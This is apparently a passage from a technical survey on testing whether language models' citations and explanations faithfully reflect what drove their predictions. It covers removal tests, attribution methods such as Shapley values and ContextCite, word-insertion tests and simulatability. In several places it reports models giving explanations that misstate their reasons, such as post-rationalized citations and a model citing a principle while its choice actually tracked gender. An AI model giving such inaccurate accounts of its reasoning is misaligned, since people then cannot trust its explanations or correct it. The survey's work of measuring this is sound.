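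Later results don't settle which approach is better. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) reports that on LongBench-Cite, citing after answering covered 78% of the correct citations and citing while answering covered 65%. However, F1 was only 12% for both, which suggests that most of the citations were wrong. Nearly all of the methods tested used the same 8-billion-parameter model.

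In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) question whether single sentences are the right unit for citations. They divided the documents in the English part of LongBench-Cite into numbered blocks of 1 to 32 sentences, then compared statements whose citations covered similar amounts of text. Citation F1 was lowest with blocks of one or two sentences and usually highest with blocks of four to eight. For Llama 70B statements that cited 8–15 sentences, F1 rose from 0.37 with single sentences to 0.67 with blocks of eight. Answer accuracy barely changed.

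High precision is easier to achieve with larger blocks, since a block counts as relevant if even one of its sentences is. Recall doesn't have this bias, and it also usually peaked below the largest block size. In one example, the model cited the sentence that named a person but not the next ones, which explained how he was related to someone else. When the researchers checked citations themselves, they also often had to read beyond the citation if blocks were very short, and they had to search for the relevant part if blocks had 16 or more sentences. Blocks of four to eight sentences are therefore a sensible default for long explanations.

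Block size can also change which model scores best. For statements that cited 16–31 sentences, Llama 8B scored higher than Llama 70B with blocks of two sentences (0.54 compared with 0.40), but lower with blocks of four.

### How far to trust an automatic checker

Buchmann and colleagues found that the best automatic checkers agreed with human labels on 79–83% of answers. The judge model in the study of block sizes matched human citation scores exactly in 81% of cases. On model-written summaries, the best version of Chung and colleagues' system matched the clinicians' final labels for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims.

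High agreement can be misleading when most statements are supported. In *VeriTrail* (2025), summaries of whole books contained 33 claims on average, and 14% of the claims lacked full support. A checker that accepted every claim would be right 86% of the time. A checker that correctly judged 80% of supported claims and 80% of unsupported ones would flag about 3.7 of the 4.6 unsupported claims in an average summary. It would also flag about 5.7 supported claims, so more than half of its warnings would be false.

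*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that on book summaries, model judges recognize supported statements far better than unsupported ones. Evaluators should therefore report the judges' accuracy separately for each kind, and people should review the flagged statements and a random sample of the accepted ones.

A judge that checks statements against cited passages can also be too strict. Human annotators gave the trained 8-billion-parameter model of Zhang and colleagues a citation recall of 79.6%, while GPT-4o gave it 62.0%, partly because the cited snippets contained pronouns such as "he" without the sentence that identified the person. Giving the judge the preceding sentences as well should help.

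Few tests of checkers use long documents. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) points out that the longest document in RAGTruth, a standard test, has only 2,632 tokens. It introduces a test with 337 examples averaging about 17,500 tokens, but a model inserted the errors, and real mistakes may be harder to spot. When evaluators first compare a judge with people, the 200 or so items they use should therefore come from the kind of document the judge will check and include at least 50 unsupported statements.

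### Support is not influence

Even a perfect checker can't show that a model used the passage it cites. Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were post-rationalized, meaning that the model had attached them to an answer it already had. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with smaller models. In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger, a citation that would have passed every check in this section. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still available. On questions based on Wikipedia, planted words moved the citation in roughly one case in seven.

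## Testing whether the cited passages drove the prediction

To find out whether a cited passage influenced a prediction, an evaluator can delete the passage and run the model again. The two standard scores for this test come from ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark of human highlights. Let x be the document, r the cited text, and x \ r the document without r. Let m(x)ⱼ be the model's probability for label j, the label it predicted from the full document.

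- Comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ
- Sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Suppose a model gives a diagnosis a probability of 0.95 from the full record, 0.40 without the cited passage and 0.90 from the passage alone. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the passage is removed (0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55), and sufficiency is the drop when only the passage is kept (0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05). A faithful citation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a score near zero means the passage is sufficient.

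Some methods give every token an importance score instead of citing a passage. For these, DeYoung and colleagues delete the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the changes in the prediction. They repeat this with tokens in random order to measure the effect of deleting that many tokens at random. On the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, the best method had a comprehensiveness of 0.437, compared with 0.081 for random order. On the much longer clinical trial articles, the figures were 0.046 and −0.001. The low scores on the articles are partly due to the weaker network used for the longest inputs, which was poor at the task (a macro F1 of 0.43).

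### Evidence that appears more than once

In a hypothetical case, a hospital record mentions type 2 diabetes in the patient's history, in a progress note and among the final diagnoses. A model predicts the code for diabetes, and its explanation cites the mention in the history.

| Version of the record | Probability of the code | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.95 | |
| Without the cited mention | 0.94 | 0.01 |
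| Without all three mentions | 0.30 | 0.65 |

An explanation may correctly identify the fact behind a prediction but cite only one of the three places where the document states it. An evaluator who deletes only the cited mention would conclude that it had almost no influence, because the model could still use the other two.

The evaluator should therefore group the passages that give the same information and delete them together. To find them, the evaluator can search for the term and its abbreviations, have a language model list other passages that state the same fact, and check the list by hand. If the record also contains indirect evidence, such as a line listing the diabetes drug metformin, the evaluator can run the test with and without that line and report both results.

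Deleting a lot of text can change a prediction whatever the text says, so the evaluator should also delete random groups of passages with the same total length as the cited ones, preferably from similar parts of the document. If the cited passages mattered no more than random ones, deleting them would have a larger effect than deleting any of 19 random groups about 1 time in 20.

The text that remains after a deletion should still read naturally. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) gives an example in which one sentence is about John, the next is about Charlie, and a third begins with "He". Deleting the middle sentence makes "He" refer to John, which creates a false statement. In a hospital record, a heading for final diagnoses with nothing below it would also look odd. It is safer to rewrite the affected sentences without the fact and check that nothing else has changed.

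### Cited text on its own

A sufficiency test can give the model an unusual input. A model that normally reads whole discharge summaries may receive only "T2DM, stable", with no patient details, headings or other findings. The unfamiliar format may lower its confidence, which makes a good citation look insufficient. The model may also fall back on a common label, and if that happens to match its original prediction, a useless citation looks sufficient.

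DeYoung and colleagues report some odd sufficiency scores. On the clinical trial articles, one method scored −0.138, meaning the model was more confident with only fragments than with the whole article. The model did poorly on these articles, so this is weak evidence that the fragments contained the reasons. On e-SNLI, the words with the most attention preserved the prediction less well than random words did (0.583 compared with 0.487).

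A better test keeps the document's headings and routine text, leaves the cited passages in their usual places, and removes the other evidence. The evaluator should compare the model's prediction on this version with its predictions when random passages replace the cited ones and when only the headings and routine text remain.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, include a run without any document. They measure a model's accuracy A in four conditions: with no document, with the full document, with only the top-ranked passages, and with those passages removed. They then calculate two scores:

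- Utility = (A_only − A_none) / (A_full − A_none)
- Removal impact = (A_full − A_removed) / (A_full − A_none)

Suppose accuracy is 40% with no document, 80% with the full document, 72% with only the top passages and 76% with those passages removed. Utility is (72 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.8, and removal impact is (80 − 76)/(80 − 40) = 0.1. The top passages contain most of what the model needs, but so does the rest of the document, as expected when evidence is repeated. Both scores are unreliable when the document adds little to accuracy. If accuracy with no document were 78%, a change of one percentage point in accuracy with only the top passages, or with them removed, would move the corresponding score by 0.5.

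Trinh and colleagues tested how memory affects the scores by training models on some of the source texts and comparing the passage rankings before and after. For Llama 3 8B, the overlap was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. They count this as a failure because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. That is reasonable for a tool that finds evidence, but a test of influence should lower a passage's score once the model can answer without it.

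Deleting a passage shows only whether the model needed it, so a small effect doesn't prove that the model ignored it. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used classifiers to distinguish answers based on memory from answers based on the context. When either source was enough to answer the question, models relied on the context in 87.1% of cases. A model may therefore use a fact from a passage, but produce the same answer from memory once the passage is gone.

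### Results on hospital notes and news articles

Li and colleagues, who built the RD-IV-10 dataset, ran both kinds of test on three models that assign billing codes to discharge summaries. They used the tokens with the most attention as the highlights and measured the loss in precision among the top codes rather than the change in the probability of one label.

PLM-ICD, the newest of the three models, did well with only 200 highlighted tokens, or 11–16% of the text. Its performance fell by 10% with the 50 most common codes and by 25% with the full set. But removing the highlights reduced its performance less than it reduced that of LAAT, an older model. On the data with older ICD-9 codes, the drop was also smaller than for CAML, the oldest and simplest of the three.

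Li and colleagues suggest that PLM-ICD scored lowest on comprehensiveness on those data because its pre-training helped it extract information from the text left after the highlights were removed, not because its highlights were the least faithful. That is plausible, since hospital notes repeat so much, and it would mean that comprehensiveness can penalize a model for making good use of the remaining text. It is therefore safer to use this score to compare several explanations of the same model's predictions than to compare different models.

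*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compared highlights chosen by four open models with highlights chosen by people. The texts were film-review sentences from SST, averaging 21 tokens, and news articles from RaFoLa that annotators had labeled for signs of forced labor, averaging 945 tokens. Brandl and Eberle masked the highlighted tokens step by step and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell.

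The models' highlights were at least as faithful as the human ones, especially over the first 10% of tokens masked. But on the news articles they often differed from the human highlights, with average kappas from 0.12 to 0.48 depending on the model and the sign of forced labor. This supports the earlier warning that an explanation can match a human reference poorly and still be faithful.

The researchers got the steepest falls by searching for the masking order that most reduced the model's preference. Masking the same highlights in random order had a weaker effect. They also tested only correct predictions, so the results don't show how well the models explain their mistakes.

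Masking also affected the long texts differently. On the news articles, the model's preference for the correct answer fell sharply at first and then partly recovered as more tokens were masked. Brandl and Eberle suggest that the articles contain conflicting evidence, so removing one phrase can change what another means. For example, an article may report that workers couldn't leave a factory and then quote the owner's denial. Deleting the first statement leaves only the denial, and deleting both leaves no evidence either way. An average over several deletion sizes can hide this recovery, so evaluators should plot the whole curve.

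The study also tested methods that calculate importance from the network's gradients. These often gave the most weight to formatting, such as the special token at the start of every input. The network needs that token to work properly, but a reader can't learn anything about forced labor from it.

### Measuring the influence of every passage

Deleting the cited passages can't reveal an influential passage that the explanation left out. To find one, the evaluator has to estimate the influence of every passage in the document.

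The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes each passage in turn and scores it by how much the prediction changes. For 500 paragraphs, this takes 501 model calls, including one with the full document. It has the same problem with repetition, since each of the three mentions of diabetes would score about 0.01 because the other two remain when it is deleted.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle repetition better. Imagine adding the passages to an empty document one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of passage i is its average effect at the moment it is added:

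φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of passages added before i, and v(S) is the model's probability for its original prediction when given only S. If the three mentions are interchangeable and the rest of the record stays in place, they share the total effect of 0.65 equally, so each scores about 0.22.

An exact calculation requires the model's output for every possible subset of passages. With n passages there are 2ⁿ subsets, or about a million for 20 passages and 3.3 × 10¹⁵⁰ for 500. Researchers instead sample random orders of the passages, but 100 orders of 500 passages still require about 50,000 model calls.

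*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) reduced the time by scoring whole passages first and examining sentences and words only in the important ones. It also stored the answers the model had already produced, so that a single pass could check whether a new version of the input led to one of them. For prompts with ten passages, word-level scores based on 100 orders had taken 12 to 20 hours per question, and the new method took about an hour or less. With 10 orders, the time for the larger of two models fell from about two hours to five minutes. Scores for whole passages took less than ten seconds on a network that encodes each passage separately, because the method could reuse the encodings. Most current models don't encode passages separately, so this last result may not transfer to them.

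ContextCite is much cheaper. It creates random versions of the document, each of which keeps every passage with a probability of one half, and records the probability p of the original response for each version. It then fits a linear model:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if the version includes passage i and 0 otherwise, and the weight wᵢ is the passage's score. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero. It can work with fewer runs than there are passages because, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains, a model often relies on only a few passages for a given piece of text. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences. They tested the method with 32 to 256 runs and argue that the number needed grows with k log n, where k is the number of passages that matter and n is the total number of passages. If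 k stays the same, going from 98 passages to 500 would raise the number of runs needed by only about a third.

This saving depends on k being small. If a label depends on dozens of weak signs across a novel, k is large and 32 runs are unlikely to be enough.

Repetition is also a problem for the linear model, though a smaller one than for leave-one-out. Suppose the probability of the diabetes code is 0.92 with one mention left and 0.94 with two. A linear fit to all eight combinations, without LASSO, gives each mention the same positive weight, so it identifies all three. But it predicts a probability of 0.66 with all three removed, when the true figure is 0.30. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding some runs out of the fit and checking whether the scores predict their results. Evaluators should always do this, since it takes only a few more calls.

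The table gives the number of calls for one prediction from a document of 500 paragraphs. For the two methods that work in stages, it assumes 25 sections of 20 paragraphs each.

| Method | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 3.3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | About 50,000 |
| The same in two stages, as in TextGenSHAP, if 3 sections matter | About 8,500 |
| Leave-one-out | 501 |
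| Leave-one-out in two stages, keeping 5 sections | 127 |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 |
| SelfCite, which scores only proposed citations | Up to 20 per statement |

The length of each call matters too. At 100 tokens per paragraph, leave-one-out requires processing about 25 million tokens. ContextCite with 32 runs requires about 0.8 million, partly because each run omits about half of the document.

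The two-stage version of leave-one-out comes from *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024), which also reuses computations for the text before each deletion, saving about half the work, and uses a small model from the same family in place of the large one. Together, such methods made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. But if the three mentions of diabetes are in different sections, deleting any one section changes little, and the first stage may discard all three. The small model's scores also reflect its own behavior, so the evaluator should retest the highest-scoring passages on the model whose explanations are being tested.

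More recent methods mostly reduce the number of calls further. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses the results of earlier runs to choose which passages to include next, and needs up to 30% fewer calls. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) search a long context for the responsible passages, because they found that existing methods such as Shapley values performed worse or required too much computation on long contexts.

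Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that an algorithm can estimate all leave-one-out scores with a number of model calls that doesn't grow with document length. For an error proportional to ε, it needs on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε calls, and no algorithm of the same kind can do fundamentally better. The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly enough when the algorithm partly suppresses tokens. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and the researchers tested it on a model with only 1 billion parameters. For 500 paragraphs, the saving over the 501 calls of standard leave-one-out scoring may be small, depending on the required precision and a constant that the formula omits. The saving would matter more for scoring 50,000 single tokens. The estimates would still have the same weakness as other leave-one-out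 scores when evidence is repeated.

### Using removal to train a model

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used removal tests to improve a model's citations without human labels. For each statement, the model proposes ten citations. The method scores each one by how probable the statement is with only the cited sentences (E), compared with the document C without them:

reward = log p(statement | E) − log p(statement | C \ E)

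This combines sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and takes two calls per citation. The ten citations proposed per statement included only 4.8 different ones on average, so about ten calls were usually enough.

On LongBench-Cite, choosing the proposal with the highest reward raised citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model to prefer such citations raised F1 to 77.9 without any removal runs at inference, and combining the two methods raised it to 79.1. ContextCite reached 64.3 with 32 runs and 68.9 with 256, but it used a model with no special training in citation. This F1 measures support, so the gains are not direct evidence that the citations became more faithful.

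The reward is also higher for longer citations when evidence is repeated. In the diabetes case, suppose the cited mention alone gives a probability of 0.90 and all three alone give 0.93. The reward is log(0.90/0.94) = −0.04 for citing one mention and log(0.93/0.30) = 1.13 for citing all three. This is useful if readers want all the evidence, but a model can learn to cite more text than it needs. In one experiment, training without a correction for length increased the average citation from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens and lowered precision from 77.9 to 62.9. With the correction, which added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training pairs, precision rose to 82.3.

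A model trained on removal scores needs a different test afterwards. High scores on the same measure would show mainly that the training worked.

### Testing a written explanation that cites passages

These methods can test a free-text explanation if the evaluator treats each reason in it as a claim about influence.

1. Run the model with the full document and with no document.
2. List the reasons in the explanation. For each one, group the cited passages with any others that give the same information.
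3. Remove one group at a time, then all of them together. Compare the effects with those of random groups of the same length.
4. Keep the cited groups in an otherwise neutral version of the document.
5. Run ContextCite on the full document to look for influential passages that the explanation doesn't mention. For the invented heart-failure patient, this could reveal the template line "daily weights".

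A model that explains before it answers should write a new explanation for each version of the document. If the original explanation or reasoning stays in the input, it still contains the evidence that the evaluator has just deleted. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem in a response that gives a man's year of birth and then his age. Once the year is in the response, the source text has little effect on the age.

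For an explanation with four reasons, the first four steps take 8 runs plus 19 random deletions if the groups are of similar length. With 64 runs for ContextCite, the total is 91 per document. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the evaluator has to estimate them by repeating each run and counting the labels. Fewer than ten repetitions would usually be enough to detect a fall from 0.95 to 0.30, but detecting a fall from 0.95 to 0.94 would take about 8,000 for each version.

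| Without the cited groups | With only the cited groups | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction changes | It stays the same | The cited passages drove the prediction. |
| The prediction changes | It changes | The model needed the passages but also relied on something the explanation omits. |
| The prediction stays the same | It stays the same | The model had other evidence or knew the answer. The run with no document helps to tell which. |
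| The prediction stays the same | It changes | The cited passages probably had little influence. |

Even the first result shows only that the passages affected the prediction. The model may still have misunderstood them, as GPT-4 Turbo did with the stroke patient's note in *DiReCT*.

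## Testing whether the explanation names what changes the prediction

Removal tests examine the passages an explanation cites, but many explanations cite none, so other tests check what the explanation says. The evaluator edits the input until the prediction changes, which reveals one thing the model responded to, and then checks whether the model's explanation for the edited input mentions it.

### Inserting a word

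The best-known version comes from Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original input and record the label.
2. Insert a word or short phrase and run the model again.
3. If the label stays the same, try another word or another position.
4. If the label changes, look for the inserted word in the new explanation. If it isn't there, count the explanation as unfaithful.

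In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with a symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model labeled the pair neutral. Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the label to contradiction, but the new explanation was "A man is not a tall person," which doesn't mention the color.

The researchers tested four small models on sentence pairs and short questions. Some of the inserted words came from a network trained to find words that change the label, and others were random adjectives and adverbs. Together, the two kinds of insertion changed the label for 57–67% of the inputs. The test found an unfaithful explanation for 31–37% of the inputs in e-SNLI, 43–52% in ComVE and 49–59% in CoS-E.

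These figures count an input as a failure if the search finds even one influential word that the explanation omits, so they are not overall rates of unfaithfulness. Suppose a model mentions the influential word 80% of the time. If the search finds one such word per input, the model fails on 20% of inputs. If it finds ten, and the omissions are independent, the model fails on 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A long document has many more places to insert a word, so evaluators should instead report the share of label changes that the explanations account for.

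Atanasova and colleagues also tested explanations by building a new input from the reasons given, without inserting anything. One explanation for a neutral label was "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When the model received "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as a new pair, it predicted entailment, so the stated reason did not lead to the original label. This works on e-SNLI because so many of its explanations follow templates, unlike explanations of several paragraphs.

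Dhaini and colleagues use a more flexible method. A model answers a question from the explanation alone, the explanation is edited as little as possible to support a different answer, and the model answers again. Because the model doesn't process the whole document again, the method takes little compute, but it can't show what in the document influenced the prediction.

### Why a model that mentions everything can look faithful

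An explanation that repeats the whole input always contains the inserted word, so it passes the insertion test without showing which words mattered. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking whether explanations mention influential words more often than words that made little difference.

They also measured influence by degree. The original test counts a shift in a label's probability from 49% to 51% if it changes the top label, but it can ignore a shift from 1% to 49%. The new version uses the total variation distance (TVD):

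TVD = ½ × the sum over all labels of |P(label) − Q(label)|

P is the model's probability for a label before the insertion, and Q is the probability afterwards. Suppose an insertion leaves entailment at 10%, lowers neutral from 80% to 15%, and raises contradiction from 10% to 75%. The TVD is ½ × (0 + 0.65 + 0.65) = 0.65. The faithfulness score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the TVD and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A score of zero means that the words the explanations mention change the prediction no more, on average, than the words they leave out.

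The two tests can rank explanations in opposite orders. When Llama 2 70B answered before explaining, 24% of its explanations failed the original test on ECQA and 29% failed on e-SNLI, so the ECQA explanations looked slightly better. The other test favored e-SNLI, with a correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.08 on ECQA. The ECQA explanations often repeated large parts of the question, so they contained the inserted word whether or not it affected the prediction.

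Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, examined this problem in 75 models. They asked the models that can follow instructions for explanations ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and measured two rates:

- Hit rate = the share of label-changing words that the explanation mentions
- False-mention rate = the share of words that did not change the label but that the explanation mentions anyway

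Longer explanations tend to raise both rates, but the original test measures only the hit rate, so it favors long explanations. Correlation can instead favor short ones, because most insertions don't change the predicted label. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the label predicted by Qwen 2.5 72B. When label changes are that rare, false mentions lower the correlation much more than missed words do.

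The table shows the effect for an invented model with a hit rate of 80% and a false-mention rate of 20%. Influence here means whether the label changed.

| Share of insertions that change the label | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.60 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.31 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.07 |

If label changes are rarer in long documents, an evaluator who compares correlations could wrongly conclude that the model's explanations are less informative for long documents than for short ones.

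The 2025 study introduced F-AUROC to avoid this. Each length instruction gives one point on a graph of hit rate (vertical) against false-mention rate (horizontal). F-AUROC is the area under the outer boundary of these points and the two corners for mentioning nothing and mentioning everything. Suppose a model's short explanations have a false-mention rate of 10% and a hit rate of 40%, and its long ones have 50% and 90%. The area is 0.02 + 0.26 + 0.475 = 0.755. A model that always repeats the input has 100% for both rates and an area of 0.5, the lowest possible score.

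Larger models in the same family had higher F-AUROC scores. Siegel and colleagues caution that their tasks involved everyday common sense, where the reason a model uses usually also sounds good to people. The result may not hold when the true reason would look bad, such as an applicant's gender.

### What breaks on long documents

The first problem is that a long document may need many more insertions to find one that changes the label. For illustration, if one insertion in 20 changes the label of a short input but only one in 500 does so for a long document, finding each change takes 25 times as many insertions on average. The real rates depend on the model and the task.

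| | Short input | Long document |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per input | 30 | 5,000 |
| Insertions per label change | 20 | 500 |
| Runs for 1,000 label changes | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Tokens to process | 0.6 million | 2.5 billion |

An evaluator can save some computation by generating explanations only for the 1,000 insertions that changed the label and for 1,000 randomly chosen insertions that did not. This balanced sample also makes correlations comparable across document lengths. But the model still has to make all 500,000 predictions.

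Random changes in a model's answers are a bigger problem when real label changes are rare. If a model changes its answer in 1% of runs when nobody edits the document, 500,000 runs will include about 5,000 accidental changes and only 1,000 real ones. Most of the explanations counted as failures would have omitted a word that had no effect. Turning off random sampling helps, but it may not make a model's outputs completely repeatable. The evaluator should therefore run both the original and the edited document several times before attributing a change to the edit.

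Matching words is also a poor test of a long explanation. Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 examples by hand and found no paraphrases of inserted words, but their inputs and explanations were short. A 600-word explanation of a diagnosis might use the inserted word "severe" to describe another symptom, or use "serious" instead. Siegel and colleagues point out that calling a detail irrelevant would also count as mentioning it.

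Even a perfect test of this kind would mostly measure responses to adjectives and adverbs. A lawyer cares much more about whether an explanation reveals that a missed deadline decided the case than whether it mentions the word "quietly".

Tests of this kind on long documents seem to be rare. Most studies in this section use sentence pairs, short questions or short profiles. The longest inputs include news articles and film reviews, and the reviews in DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark average 774 tokens. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) used reviews from that benchmark, along with sentence pairs. Similar tests may exist for clinical notes or court cases, but little published evidence supports the methods below at those lengths.

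### Editing facts, paragraphs and sections

Matton and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 never mentioned gender when it chose between two nurses. Their method edits facts instead of inserting words. A second language model lists the facts in a question, suggests other plausible values for each, and rewrites the question with one fact changed or removed. For each fact, the researchers measure how much changing it shifts the model's answers and how often the model's explanations imply that it mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures.

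An evaluator can apply the same method to a long document. In the invented derailment case, suppose the model assigns "at fault" a probability of 0.90 when given the original report. The evaluator makes one edit at a time and collects new explanations.

| Edit to the report | Probability of "at fault" | Effect | Explanations that give the fact as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log now records an inspection in April. | 0.20 | 0.70 | 95% |
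| The contract now requires yearly inspections. | 0.40 | 0.50 | 90% |
| The company no longer has a fine for an earlier accident. | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0% |
| The flood now closes the line in April as well as May. | 0.60 | 0.30 | 20% |
| The train is now on time instead of 20 minutes late. | 0.90 | 0.00 | 30% |

The explanations never mention the earlier fine, although it affects the verdict almost as much as the terms of the contract do. The correlation of 0.58 doesn't reveal this omission. An evaluator should publish the table as well as the score, since a developer can act on the row about the fine.

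A test for long documents needs several changes to the usual procedure:

1. **Choose facts that matter, and some that shouldn't.** An expert can list the facts that could decide the case. The evaluator should add a few irrelevant ones, such as the template line in the heart-failure note, because the expert would not expect them to have any effect.
2. **Edit every mention of a fact.** If the ejection fraction changes in the ultrasound report but not in the discharge summary, the test measures how the model handles a contradiction.
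3. **Vary the position.** Place the same fact near the beginning, in the middle and near the end of different versions. The model may use a fact on page 40 but mention it less often than one on page 2.
4. **Edit paragraphs or sections if the label depends on many signs.** Changing one sentence won't make a novel's narrator reliable. Rewriting six scenes might.
5. **Match meaning instead of words.** Ask a judge model whether the explanation presents the fact as a reason for the prediction, and in which direction.
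6. **Score the weight given to the fact.** An explanation may devote three paragraphs to the flood and half a sentence to the missing inspection in April. It mentions both, but it misleads the reader about which one mattered more. A judge can rate each fact as decisive, contributing, mentioned in passing or absent, and the evaluator can compare these ratings with the measured effects.

The judge needs its own check against human ratings. In their 2025 study, Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to detect mentions, and early results suggested this could introduce other kinds of errors.

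With 20 facts, two alternative versions of each and ten runs per version, the test takes 400 runs per document, plus ten for the original. For 100 documents of 5,000 tokens, that is about 205 million input tokens, less than a tenth of what the word-insertion test above uses. Ten runs estimate a probability only roughly, with a standard error of up to 0.16. Matton and colleagues reduce this error by pooling data across questions, assuming that similar facts have effects of similar size.

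A model can also explain its label by editing the text. Kalyvas and colleagues had ten models label a text, change it as little as possible to flip their own label, and then label the result. They count an edit as faithful if the label flips. The share of successful edits rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. When the researchers asked for the key reasons behind the original label before requesting the edit, the edits matched human highlights better but were less faithful.

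For a 5,000-word report, it would take less work to prompt the model for the five changes most likely to reverse its verdict and then test them. But if the model's explanation omits its reliance on the earlier fine, its suggested changes may omit the fine too, so they can't replace an expert's list of facts.

### Predicting the model's other answers

A broader test measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to other inputs, a property called simulatability. The observer sees the model's original answer and a new input, then predicts the new answer once with the explanation and once without it. This test still requires edits, but nobody has to decide whether a particular word counts as a mention.

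*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses a score that adjusts for how easy the predictions already were:

Normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they correct a third of its errors, so the gain is 0.10/0.30 = 33%.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of inputs from seven datasets, on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five language models served as observers, including some of the 18. Explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, with normalized gains from 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The average gain ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

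Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

The inputs were short, with published examples of about 35 to 55 words, and most were profiles that the researchers made from tables of data. Paired inputs differed in at most two features. Any two real court judgments differ in hundreds of details, so an evaluator would have to edit the documents to make such pairs.

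If the observer doesn't read the whole document, a long, detailed explanation may help simply because it summarizes the facts. The observer should therefore receive a neutral summary of the same length in the condition without an explanation.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations helped both people and language models make predictions, but that the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

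*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen et al., 2025) came closer to testing long explanations by splitting each one into separate points. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo explains that a news summary should include the key event, a reader would expect its summary of an article on the opening of the Paris Olympics to mention the ceremony. For news summaries, 81–89% of the points correctly predicted what the model's output for a new input contained, compared with only 51–59% for medical advice.

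The medical explanations were also harder to test. GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of them correctly, compared with 96% of the explanations for news summaries. Only 52 of the 90 new medical questions contained everything needed to apply the original explanation. An explanation of a diagnosis in a hospital note would probably be more like the explanations of medical advice than those of news summaries.

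### Do these tests measure faithfulness?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the existing tests don't suit self-explanations. They raise three objections:

- Language models can give different answers to the same input, so a single changed answer proves little.
- Small changes in form, such as a missing comma, can change an answer. A test may then measure sensitivity to form instead of the influence of a fact.
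- Edits are unreliable. A model may ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training, and unnatural text may make it refuse to answer or give it patterns to exploit.

They also doubt that a model has special access to the process that produced its answer, because it generates its explanation the same way it generates the answer. They conclude that researchers should also ask whether explanations help people act, though they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

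*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which appeared five months earlier, addresses several of these points. Herrewijnen and colleagues set simulatability aside because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

The earlier paper addresses random variation fairly well. Its researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the best score an observer could get by always knowing the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, this limit was 78% and the measured gain was 36%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the first model's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of the second's.

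The paper also avoids most unnatural edits by using real records, and it reached the same conclusions with reworded prompts. Neither step shows how often a change in form alone would have changed an answer. An evaluator can measure this by adding edits that preserve meaning, such as changing the date format. If these edits change the prediction nearly as often as edits to the facts do, the test is not informative for that model.

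The evidence for self-knowledge is weaker. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations had higher normalized gains, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family, which is evidence that they contain something an outside model can't supply. But the other models' explanations still produced 88–95% of the gain, so most of the benefit may come from sensible remarks about the task that any good model could make. Reports of simulatability should include this comparison.

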